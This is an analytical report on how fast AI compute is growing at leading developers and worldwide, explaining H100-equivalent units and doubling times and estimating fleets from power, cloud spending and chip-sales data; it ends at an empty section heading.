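# Compute growth at leading AI developers and in the world as a whole: what different annual multiples imply

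## What is growing, and in what units

In the AI industry, "compute" means both the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the amount of calculation those chips can do. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, have lately grown their compute faster than the world as a whole has. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an article from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's total grew about threefold in 2025. If leading developers quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, what happens, and how long can that continue?

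If a developer's compute grows 4× a year while the world's grows 3×, the developer's share of the world's compute rises by a third each year (4 ÷ 3 = 1.33). A share cannot pass 100%, and one that starts at one fifth would reach that limit in less than six years. At least one of the two rates therefore has to change, but it is unclear which one, when, and how reliable the two figures are. Published growth rates for "AI compute" run from about 2.5× to 5× a year, and much of that spread arises because people count different things.

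### The H100-equivalent

AI chips are awkward to add up. Nvidia sells several generations of graphics processors (GPUs), Google designs its own chips (TPUs), Amazon has a line called Trainium, and a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. The usual remedy is to convert everything into one reference chip, Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, divides each chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, and multiplies the result by the number of chips:

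capacity in H100e = Σ (number of chips of type *i*) × (peak of type *i* ÷ peak of an H100)

A Google TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents, or H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 performs about two thirds as many as an H100, so one and a half of them equal one H100e. "8-bit" means that each number in the calculation takes up eight binary digits. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, and Epoch AI chose 8-bit because the major labs now use it widely for both training and inference (running a finished model). "Dense" excludes the higher speeds that makers advertise for calculations in which the chip may skip zeros. Some older chips cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses the 16-bit figure for them.

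One H100e is about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports a peak of 2.0 × 10^20 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic for xAI's Colossus, a cluster of 200,000 H100 and H200 chips. That is 10^15 per chip, and switching to 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles the speed.

All of this refers to peak performance, the maximum on the manufacturer's specification sheet. Epoch AI calls this measure "an imperfect proxy", and chips in use perform well below it. When Pilz and colleagues estimate what machine a training run needed, they assume that its chips achieve 40% of their peak. This fraction, called utilisation, varies by task and operator.

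Much of the lost time is spent waiting for data. A model writing a reply has to fetch its parameters and the text so far from memory repeatedly, and it may do little arithmetic on each number it fetches. When that happens, memory speed limits how fast the model runs. Large models are also spread over many chips, so the links between chips matter too. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls computational operations "only half the story" for this reason. For example, *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) notes that Trainium2 has about 66% of an H100's operations but a similar amount of memory. Memory would not work as a single replacement measure either. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* cites growth of 4.1× a year in the total memory bandwidth of the AI chips shipped, but notes that the figure leaves out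 designs such as Groq's, which build the memory into the chip and have no separate high-bandwidth memory to count.

The measured growth rate depends on the unit, sometimes heavily. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent on long, multi-step tasks. Epoch's overview page *AI chips* gives a November 2026 result in which the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6× in a year, against 2.6× for 8-bit compute. The details come from a Russian summary on the technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The 4.6× figure, with a 90% range of 4.2× to 5.1×, compares all chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026. Each simulated request carries 262,000 tokens (fragments of words) of stored context and adds about 1,000 new ones,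 so the workload depends heavily on memory. Nvidia's GB300 performs eight times as well as the older H200 on this workload, a far bigger lead than it has in peak operations.

The index's figures are modeled estimates, however, and in a check using the AI model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput. A good part of the jump also comes from a single change of chip generation. The index's estimated gain for the next Nvidia platform is about 2.2×.

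The choice of unit has little effect on a developer's share of world compute if the developer uses roughly the same mix of chips as everyone else, because the unit cancels out. It matters more when the mix differs. Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the B200, the GB300 and related models) supplied about 73% of the world's agentic inference capacity in mid-2026 but only 50% of its peak operations, so a developer with few of them would probably have a smaller share when compute is measured by inference capacity than when it is measured in H100e. Growth rates in different units aren't comparable, so it would be a serious mistake to compare a developer's 4× in H100e with the world's 4.6× in inference capacity and conclude that the world's compute is growing faster.

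### Four pairs that growth figures run together

The *installed base* is all the AI computing capacity in existence at a given date. *New capacity* is what chip makers ship in a given period. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the installed base tripled, while new capacity was 2.7 times that of 2024. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November 2026, puts the growth of new capacity at 2.5× a year since 2024. These figures are compatible because the base can grow faster than new capacity for a time. Suppose the base grows from 100 to 300 in one year, an addition of 200. If new capacity then grows 2.5× a year, the next year adds 500 and the base reaches 800, a growth of 2.67×. The year after adds 1,250 and the base reaches 2,050, a growth of 2.56×. The growth rate of the base approaches that of new capacity, so projecting the base forward at 3× a year while new capacity grows at 2.5×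 will overestimate it.

Press reports can easily confuse these units. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues write in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world has about 20 million AI chips and that the number should double roughly every nine months. The 20 million in Epoch AI's article counts H100-equivalents, and nine months is Epoch AI's doubling time for the computing power sold each quarter. Chips also take time to go from sale to first use. If the total sold triples every year, a three-month lag means that about a quarter of it is not yet running.

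*Compute owned* can be smaller or larger than *compute used*. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from cloud companies. Google owned roughly five million H100e at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, but much of that serves cloud customers, advertising and search. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.6 million for Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind. A sum that mixes owners with users counts some chips twice, such as the some 300,000 H100e in Colossus 1, all of which Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent from xAI (now SpaceXAI). Some use could also be assigned to more than one company. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and counting those chips as OpenAI's would raise OpenAI's total by around 25%, according to Epoch AI. Compute used is the relevant measure for the opening question, which concerns the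 compute available to developers.

Then there is the *whole fleet* of a developer as against *one training run*. A fleet has a speed, in operations per second. A training run has a total, in operations, which the literature abbreviates to FLOP (floating-point operations):

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × duration

The largest training run in one Epoch AI summary is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size would take 72 days on 200,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilisation. Big developers use most of their chips for other work. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development and inference in 2025, and that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. So a developer's fleet can quadruple while its largest run stays the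 same size, if the extra chips go to serving users. The largest run can also grow faster than the fleet for some years, by using a larger share of it or lasting longer.

The last pair is *compute* and *spending on compute*. For chip purchases the link is a product:

growth of compute bought = growth of spending × growth of price-performance

Price-performance, the computing capacity that a dollar buys, has grown 1.49× a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. It was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers turned to Blackwell, so the average is a poor guide to any single year. Epoch AI estimates that capital expenditure (capex) by the hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres, has recently grown about 70% a year. Multiplying the two growth rates (1.7 × 1.49) gives about 2.5×, which happens to match the observed growth of new capacity.

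A developer that rents compute has a bill that depends on how much it uses and the current rental price. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending at 4× a year for Anthropic and 3× for OpenAI. Both multiples are in dollars, and growth in H100e can differ. Compute grows faster than spending when chips get cheaper, and more slowly when scarcity raises rents. The hourly rent for a GPU rose by around 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Growth also differs when capacity is measured in electrical power. OpenAI's data-centre capacity tripled each year in gigawatts but quadrupled in H100e, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

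### Annual multiples and doubling times

An annual multiple *g* is the factor by which a quantity grows in a year, so 3× means that it triples (an increase of 200%). After *t* years the quantity has grown by a factor of *g* to the power *t*. The doubling time *T* is the time at which that factor equals 2, which gives

*T* = ln 2 ÷ ln *g*

in years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Annual multiple | Doubling time | Growth over five years | A series with about this rate |
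|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 20.5 months | 7.6× | Chip performance per dollar since 2023 (Epoch AI) |
| 2× | 12 months | 32× | Power needs of leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 (Pilz and colleagues) |
| 2.5× | 9.1 months | 98× | New capacity since 2024 (Epoch AI) |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 243× | The world's installed base in 2025 (Epoch AI) |
| 4× | 6 months | 1,024× | OpenAI's fleet, 2024 and 2025 (Epoch AI) |
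| 5× | 5.2 months | 3,125× | Compute of the largest training runs since 2020 (Epoch AI) |

Doubling times make these rates look closer together than they are. The doubling times for 3× and 4× annual growth differ by about a month and a half, but after five years the faster series has grown 4.2 times as much as the slower one. Small errors in the rate compound in the same way, so if the world's compute could be growing at either 2.5× or 3× a year, the two projections of its size in five years differ by a factor of 2.5.

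### Why developers think in multiples

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. It relates a model's prediction error (for a language model, how badly it guesses the next piece of a text) to the compute, data and parameters that went into training. In its simplest form, with compute *C* alone,

error = *E* + *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

where *E* is an error that no amount of compute removes, and *a* and *b* are constants that come out of the fit. Compute sits inside a power, and so equal *factors* of compute buy equal proportional cuts in the removable part of the error. Take *b* = 0.1 as a round number for illustration. Doubling compute then cuts the removable error by 7%, and doubling it again cuts what is left by another 7%. Halving it takes a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, which is five years of growth at 4× a year. The next halving takes 1,024 times as much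 again. A hundred thousand extra H100e are therefore a great step for a developer that has a hundred thousand and a minor one for a developer that has two million. Satariano and colleagues describe confidence in these laws as the belief behind the whole build-out, with technology leaders arguing that whoever has the most compute will build the best systems and take the largest profits.

A scaling law describes how a model's error changes as compute increases, but it does not predict whether compute will increase. The growth rates of fleets and chip sales are economic trends rather than laws. They depend on budgets, contracts and factory capacity, and can change within a year. According to Epoch AI, new capacity grew roughly 6× in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since. Epoch AI warns that there is still too little evidence to establish stable trendlines for developers.

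### The largest training runs

The best-known growth rate is for the compute used in single training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the compute of the largest language-model runs has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4× to 6×. Older estimates are a little lower, such as the 4.2× a year for 2018 to 2024 that Pilz and colleagues cite. Epoch AI's figure is consistent with spending, since training costs have risen 3.5× a year and multiplying that by 1.49, the yearly growth in compute per dollar, gives 5.2×.

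The compute used in the largest training runs has grown faster than the performance of the supercomputers they run on. Pilz and colleagues find that the performance of the leading company-owned AI supercomputers grew 3.0× a year between 2019 and 2025, while the largest runs became 1.4× longer each year. Together, these imply that compute per run grew 4.2× a year. Runs cannot keep getting longer at this rate for long. A three-month run would become a sixteen-month run in five years, which is hard to imagine in an industry that replaces its models every few months. Runs could also grow by using more of each cluster, because the largest company clusters had about ten times the performance that the largest runs required.

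Epoch AI observes that OpenAI's fourfold fleet growth roughly matches the trend in training runs. However, the training-run figure is a poor proxy for fleet growth, and it has become harder to check because data on leading developers' closed models have been scarce since early 2025.

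## Measuring how fast the leading developers' compute grows

AI developers rarely disclose which chips they use, so outsiders have to infer a developer's compute from evidence such as the electrical power of its data centres, its cloud bill, or the chips at sites they can trace to it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes models based on each of these types of evidence, covering the five leading developers. In each model, Epoch AI draws the uncertain inputs many times from plausible ranges, takes the median result as its estimate, and reports a 90% interval between the 5th and 95th percentiles. The intervals depend partly on the judgement used to choose the input ranges.

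### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025.

To convert these figures into H100e, Epoch AI has to judge what kind of power OpenAI meant. It puts 90% probability on IT power, the peak draw of the computing equipment alone. If OpenAI meant the power of whole facilities, including cooling, the equipment's power would be lower than these figures by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.

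The next input is the mix of chips. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, so the chips it adds stay in its fleet for years. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the mix of chips added each year resembles the mix Nvidia sold that year, allowing for a deployment lag of half a quarter to two quarters.

The next figure is the power each chip needs. A standard H100 server draws 1,275 watts per chip, and networking and other equipment add about 14%, for a total of 1,453 watts. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, needs 2,090 watts with the same equipment included, but provides as much compute as 2.53 H100s. A megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100e if the chips are H100s, or 1,210 H100e if they are GB200s.

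At the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI had about 148 chips of the Hopper generation (H100s and H200s) for every 100 Blackwells. That gives

(148 × 1 + 100 × 2.53) H100e ÷ (148 × 1,453 + 100 × 2,090) watts ≈ 946 H100e per megawatt

and 1,900 MW would then hold about 1.8 million H100e. Epoch AI's median is slightly lower, at 1.74 million, partly because the fleet still includes A100s, an older and less efficient chip. Epoch AI gives these estimates for the three years (the last three columns are simple division):

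| End of year | Power | Compute (H100e) | H100e per MW | Growth in power | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 515 | | |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 643 | 3.0× | 3.7× |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 917 | 3.2× | 4.5× |

Over the two years, power grew 9.5× and compute per megawatt grew about 1.8×, so compute grew 17×. Per year, power grew 3.1× and compute per megawatt 1.33×, so compute grew about 4.1×. Better chips raised compute per megawatt by 25% in 2024 and by 43% in 2025, when Blackwell chips arrived in bulk. If OpenAI's Blackwells took longer to install than Epoch AI assumes, the 2025 figure is too high. That could well have happened, because overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations for months in early 2025.

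Rounding also makes growth in the early years uncertain. A reported 0.2 GW could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, and 0.6 GW anything from 0.55 to 0.65 GW, so power could have grown by as little as 2.2× or as much as 4.3× in 2024. For 2025, the range is much narrower, at 2.8× to 3.5×. Whether the figures measure IT power or facility power greatly affects the estimated size of the fleet but has little effect on its estimated growth, provided that OpenAI used the same definition every year.

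### The same fleet from the cloud bill

A developer's spending gives a second estimate:

compute = yearly rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. These are totals for whole years, and a fast-growing company spends far more in December than in January. Epoch AI therefore estimates the rate of spending at the end of each year, then divides it by rental prices at that time.

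For the end of 2025, this method gives 1.64 million H100e, very close to the 1.74 million from power. For the end of 2024, it gives 506,000, against 384,000 in the matching version of the power model. The two estimates for 2024 are compatible, since the spending model's 90% interval runs from 297,000 to 773,000. But they lead to quite different growth rates for 2025:

- power at both dates: 1.74 million ÷ 384,000 = 4.5×
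- spending at both dates: 1.64 million ÷ 506,000 = 3.2×

Over three years, growth of 4.5× a year gives a fleet nearly three times as large as growth of 3.2× a year. Epoch AI prefers the power model because OpenAI disclosed its capacity at the dates in question, while the spending model needs extra assumptions about how spending grew within each year. That is a good reason to trust the power model more, but it doesn't rule out the slower rate.

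### Anthropic: a cloud bill and a rival's memo

There is no power figure for Anthropic at the end of 2024, so Epoch AI works from its reported cloud spending, $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. If spending had grown smoothly by 2.7× a year, the rate at the turn of the year would have been about $4 billion. Epoch AI thinks that more of the growth came later in 2025, and its median is $3.58 billion. It takes a price of $1.95 per H100e-hour, a little below the market because Anthropic signs long contracts and uses cheaper chips from Google and Amazon:

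$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100e

The 90% interval is 145,000 to 298,000. Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* provides a partial check on the $2.5 billion spending figure. It cites a source with knowledge of the billing and reports that Anthropic paid Amazon $1.35 billion in 2024. That is a little over half of the $2.5 billion, a plausible share for a company with two main suppliers.

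OpenAI, a competitor, estimated Anthropic's power capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.4 GW, in a memo to investors with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". According to the newsletter writer taekim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI used the comparison to argue that its lead was growing. OpenAI therefore had a motive to understate Anthropic's capacity, and it may also have been wrong. Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

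Anthropic's mix of chips differs from OpenAI's. Epoch AI estimates that about 52% of Anthropic's power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide 754 H100e per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia chips and Google TPUs, which provide about 977. The weighted average is about 865 H100e per megawatt. At 1,377 MW, the median of the power range, that comes to 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. Raising the Trainium share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

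Known sites give a lower bound on Anthropic's compute. Project Rainier, a campus that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably also used an Amazon site in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100e. Together the two sites had between 500,000 and 700,000 H100e. Anthropic also rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs, so a total above one million H100e is believable.

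Anthropic's cloud bill fits the 1.4 GW figure less well. The bill of $6.8 billion was only 42% of what OpenAI spent in 2025, but 1.4 GW is about 74% of OpenAI's power. Cheaper chips or a fleet that grew mostly at the end of the year could explain some of the gap. Anthropic's later filings for its stock market listing allow a test of the second explanation.

The filings first of all support the press figures. Epoch AI had assembled the $6.8 billion from reports of $4.1 billion for training and an inferred $2.7 billion for inference. The prospectus gives $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times the 2024 figure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The bill came to $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. UA.News' *Anthropic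 commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026 alone. Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* adds that costs in the first nine months of 2026 were $14.4 billion, or 329%, higher than a year earlier, which implies about $4.4 billion for the first nine months of 2025 and $18.8 billion for the same months of 2026. Subtraction then gives the bill by quarter:

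| Quarter | Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs |
|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | about $2.0 billion |
| Q4 2025 | about $3.0 billion |
| Q1 2026 | about $3.4 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $5.6 billion |
| Q3 2026 | about $9.8 billion |

Anthropic's spending accelerated late in 2025. At the turn of the year it was running at nearly $13 billion annually, compared with $7.33 billion for 2025 as a whole. Long-term contracts in August 2025 cost about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e-hour, according to Epoch AI's reading of a survey from the research firm SemiAnalysis. At those prices, $13 billion a year rents 0.9 to 1.1 million H100e. This is close to the estimate based on OpenAI's memo and doesn't rely on the memo. It is only a rough check, because Anthropic's prices are unknown and "infrastructure" may include more than chips.

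### How much weight the growth rates can bear

Anthropic's compute grew 5.7× in 2025 on Epoch AI's medians (1.19 million ÷ 209,000), or between about 4.3× and 5.3× if the year-end figure comes from the cloud bill instead. For OpenAI and Anthropic together,

(1,743,000 + 1,190,000) ÷ (386,000 + 209,000) = 4.9×

Using the spending estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2024 lowers this to 4.1×. The two companies' totals also differ slightly in scope. Anthropic's total includes the compute that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to sell Claude to their own customers, perhaps 10% of the total in 2025, because Anthropic pays for it. OpenAI doesn't pay for the equivalent compute at Microsoft, so Epoch AI leaves it out. This difference has little effect on the growth estimate unless these portions changed a lot during the year.

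A bigger weakness is the small number of observations. Anthropic has two, which give one growth rate and nothing to compare it with. Any error in the end-2024 figure directly changes that rate. Even if the end-2025 figure is right, the 90% interval for end-2024 allows growth of anywhere from 4.0× to 8.2×. OpenAI has three observations, so its growth can be measured over two years. This reduces the effect of errors, because the annual rate is the square root of the total growth. If OpenAI's one-year growth of 4.5× is 30% too high, the true rate is 3.5×. If its two-year growth of 17× is 30% too high, the true annual rate is 3.6× rather than 4.1×.

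The combined 4.9× also reflects an unusual year. Anthropic began 2025 with about half of OpenAI's compute and was catching up, with revenue growing about tenfold. A company can't keep catching up that quickly indefinitely. As it gets closer to its rival, its growth contributes more to the combined rate but is also likely to slow. "Between 4× and 5× in 2025" is therefore a safer description than 4.9×, and a single year of growth doesn't establish a trend.

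### Five developers

Epoch AI published estimates for all five leading developers in September 2026. The end-2024 column comes from its documentation, except for OpenAI's figure.

| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval for end of 2025 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 3.8× |
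| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 3.0× |

The medians for 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100e, 4.2 times the sum for 2024. The interval for SpaceXAI is by far the narrowest because most of its chips are at two sites near Memphis, where Epoch AI can count them. At the end of 2025, Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells (about 276,000 H100e), and the first phase of Colossus 2 added 110,000 GB200s (about 278,000 H100e). The remaining uncertainty is about some rented capacity and whether part of Colossus 2's second phase was already running. The documentation puts the chance that it was at one in three, and its median for SpaceXAI is 635,000 H100e, slightly higher than the one in the September table.

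Counting sites works much less well for everyone else. Epoch AI's researchers find data centres by searching satellite images for cooling equipment, which is hard to hide, and comparing the images with building permits and company documents. In late 2025 the 13 large American sites in their data held only about 15% of all the AI compute delivered worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Five AI Data Centers Will Hit 1 GW in 2026*. OpenAI's chips in particular were spread over too many places for a count of sites to give the company's total compute.

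Google and Meta have the opposite problem. Their fleets are fairly well known, but how they divide them is not. Of Google's roughly five million H100e at the end of 2025, Epoch AI assumes that 69% were running, or about 3.4 million. Alphabet's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud, without specifying whether she meant half of the chips, the power or the money. Google Cloud also sells access to Google DeepMind's own Gemini models. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work took 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half:

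3.4 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million H100e

Some outside evidence suggests that DeepMind's share is large. Alphabet spent nearly $17 billion in 2025 on a budget line that consists mainly of shared AI research, not far below OpenAI's $19 billion for research and development. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training took about 40% of Google's compute. But that estimate is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement, because adding the compute that serves Gemini to consumers would leave almost nothing for search, advertising and everything else outside the cloud business.

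At Meta, frontier AI competes for compute with recommender systems, the models that choose posts and advertisements. Meta said early in 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, and then spent heavily on hiring for frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates Meta Superintelligence Labs' share of the company's compute at 33% to 80%, and calls its own reasoning "vibe-sy".

These guesses make the growth rates for the two labs much less certain than they appear in the table. Google's running fleet grew about 3.6× in 2025, while Epoch AI's assumed DeepMind share rose only from 44% to 46%, so DeepMind's 3.8× is essentially the growth of Google's whole fleet. Meta's running fleet grew 3.1×, and a higher assumed share plus some rented chips bring its lab's growth to 4.0×. If either company sharply changed its lab's share of chips during the year, these estimates would mostly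 not reflect it. Apart from SpaceXAI, whose compute grows in steps as each site opens, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only developers for which the figures provide much information about growth as distinct from size.

### Spending in 2026

No one has published a comparable year-end estimate for 2026, so spending is the main evidence on what has happened since. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported in November 2026 that compute spending is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× a year at OpenAI. It put Anthropic's spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion. From the middle of 2023 to the middle of that quarter is about 3.1 years, so the increase works out to a little over 4× a year. In testimony, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman put its 2026 compute bill at $50 billion, about three times the 2025 figure.

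Compute can grow much faster or slower than these multiples when rents change. If spending triples, compute grows 4× if the price per H100e-hour falls by a quarter, but only 2.3× if the price rises by 30%. In 2025 prices were falling, and Anthropic's compute grew faster than its bill. In 2026, with rents rising, its compute may have grown more slowly than its bill. SpaceX agreed to rent 110,000 chips, about 280,000 H100e, to Google for $920 million a month from October 2026. That is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, roughly three times the price of long contracts in August 2025.

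Anthropic has been buying in the same market. It normally books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand exceeded what it had booked, so it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* presumes another cause for the rise in costs, the end of temporary discounts at SpaceX. Either way, some of the 75% increase in Anthropic's bill between the second and third quarters of 2026 came from higher prices rather than more chips.

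Site counts also suggest that Anthropic's bill grew faster than its compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic gained Colossus 1 (about 280,000 H100e) and about 200,000 H100e at Project Rainier in the first half of 2026. These additions equal 40% of its fleet at the end of 2025, while its quarterly bill rose by almost 90% between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic surely added capacity elsewhere, including part of Colossus 2, so the true gap is smaller.

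A compute bill also differs from a fleet estimate because it covers a period rather than a single date. A large data centre that opens in December therefore adds a lot to the year-end fleet but almost nothing to that year's spending. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's compute to more than triple in 2026, assuming that the additional money buys more efficient chips. OpenAI's long contracts protect it from price rises on capacity it already has, but not on capacity it contracts for now.

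### Capacity targets for 2026 and 2027

Forecasts in gigawatts avoid the price problem, but they are statements of intent, and data centres often open late. According to Epoch AI, some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026, which Epoch takes to mean another year of about 4× growth in H100e. That looks slightly high for OpenAI, whose power would grow 2.6× to 3.2×, from 1.9 GW to between 5 and 6 GW. If every chip it adds is a Blackwell, at 1,140 to 1,210 H100e per megawatt, its compute would reach 5.3 to 6.7 million H100e, or 3.0 to 3.8 times the end-2025 figure. To reach 4×, OpenAI would need more power than forecast or a substantial number of chips more efficient than Blackwell.

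Forecasts for Anthropic vary more. A fleet of 5 to 6 GW would mean growth of 3.6× to 4.3× in power, whereas taekim reports that OpenAI predicted only 3 to 4 GW in its memo, or 2.1× to 2.9×. Amazon aims to bring 1 GW of Trainium online for Anthropic in 2026. Google agreed to supply a million TPUs from 2026, with more than a gigawatt of capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. Colossus 1 adds about 0.35 GW at the watts per chip given above. Together with the 1.4 GW that Anthropic already had, these announced deals come to roughly 3.8 GW, if all of it arrives by December. The memo's range is therefore not obviously too low, even though it came from a competitor.

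Such counts can easily include the same capacity twice. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes more than 1 GW of TPU systems on order for Anthropic and five data centres under construction with 1.43 GW of IT power. The two figures should not be added, because the data centres will house the TPUs. The deliveries come in about 16 stages, and the lenders expect to have paid out only about $24 billion of their $34.5 billion by summer 2027. Much of this capacity should therefore be counted in 2027.

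OpenAI forecasts internally that it will have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts at the end of 2027. If that means 12 GW, its power would grow 2.5× a year from the end of 2025, compared with 3.1× a year over the previous two years. In its memo, OpenAI predicts that Anthropic will have 7 to 8 GW at the same date, which would be growth of 2.2× to 2.4× a year. OpenAI also plans to have 30 GW by 2030. If it has 12 GW at the end of 2027 and 30 GW at the end of 2030, its power would grow by only about 1.4× a year in between, and compute per watt would have to grow almost 3× a year for its compute to keep quadrupling every year. Compute per watt grew by an average of 1.33× a year over 2024 and 2025.

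## Measuring how fast the world's installed base grows

Few chip makers publish how many AI chips they sell. The main source for the world total is Epoch AI's chip sales database, which estimates sales from revenue, prices and occasional company statements. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a separate method for each of six makers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. The Nvidia estimate matters most because, according to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the total computing power.

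### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its revenue from "compute" every quarter, separately from networking equipment such as cables and switches. Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of this revenue comes from hardware, splits it among chip types using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each part by an estimated price:

new capacity in H100e = Σ (revenue from type *i* ÷ price of type *i*) × (H100e per chip of type *i*)

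In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from its new Blackwell chips. Epoch AI puts the price of a GB200 between $33,000 and $42,000. At $37,000,

$11 billion ÷ $37,000 ≈ 297,000 chips, and 297,000 × 2.53 ≈ 750,000 H100e

The ends of the price range give estimates of 840,000 and 660,000 H100e. Nvidia's quarters end about a month later than calendar quarters, so Epoch AI assumes a constant rate of sales within each Nvidia quarter and assigns roughly two thirds of these chips to 2024.

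Prices are uncertain partly because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, so the revenue from those sales includes payment for other components. Epoch AI widens its price ranges to account for this.

Epoch AI uses less direct methods for the other makers. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip company that handles the physical design and the manufacturing orders. Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's revenue, and the price per chip from production costs plus Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon, it relies mainly on a sales volume the company disclosed for Trainium2, and for Huawei, on outside analysts' estimates. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures and least confident in its Amazon figures.

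Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has provided a useful check. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. In H100e,

- Huang's figures: 4.0 + 3.0 × 2.53 = 11.6 million
- the model: 4.3 + 2.54 × 2.53 = 10.7 million

The model underestimates the number of Blackwells by 15% but total computing power by only about 7%, because it also overestimates the number of Hoppers. One possible cause is that Epoch AI assigned too much revenue to Hopper. A billion dollars buys about 39,000 H100e of Hoppers at 2025 prices but 68,000 H100e of Blackwells, so an error in the revenue split changes the estimate of computing power even if total revenue is correct.

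According to Epoch AI, most of the 90% intervals for a single chip type in a single quarter span a factor of about two. The total is probably more accurate, since some of the errors cancel. A mistake about Nvidia's general price level would not cancel, but if it were about the same every year, it would affect the estimated growth of the installed base much less than its estimated size.

### What the database leaves out

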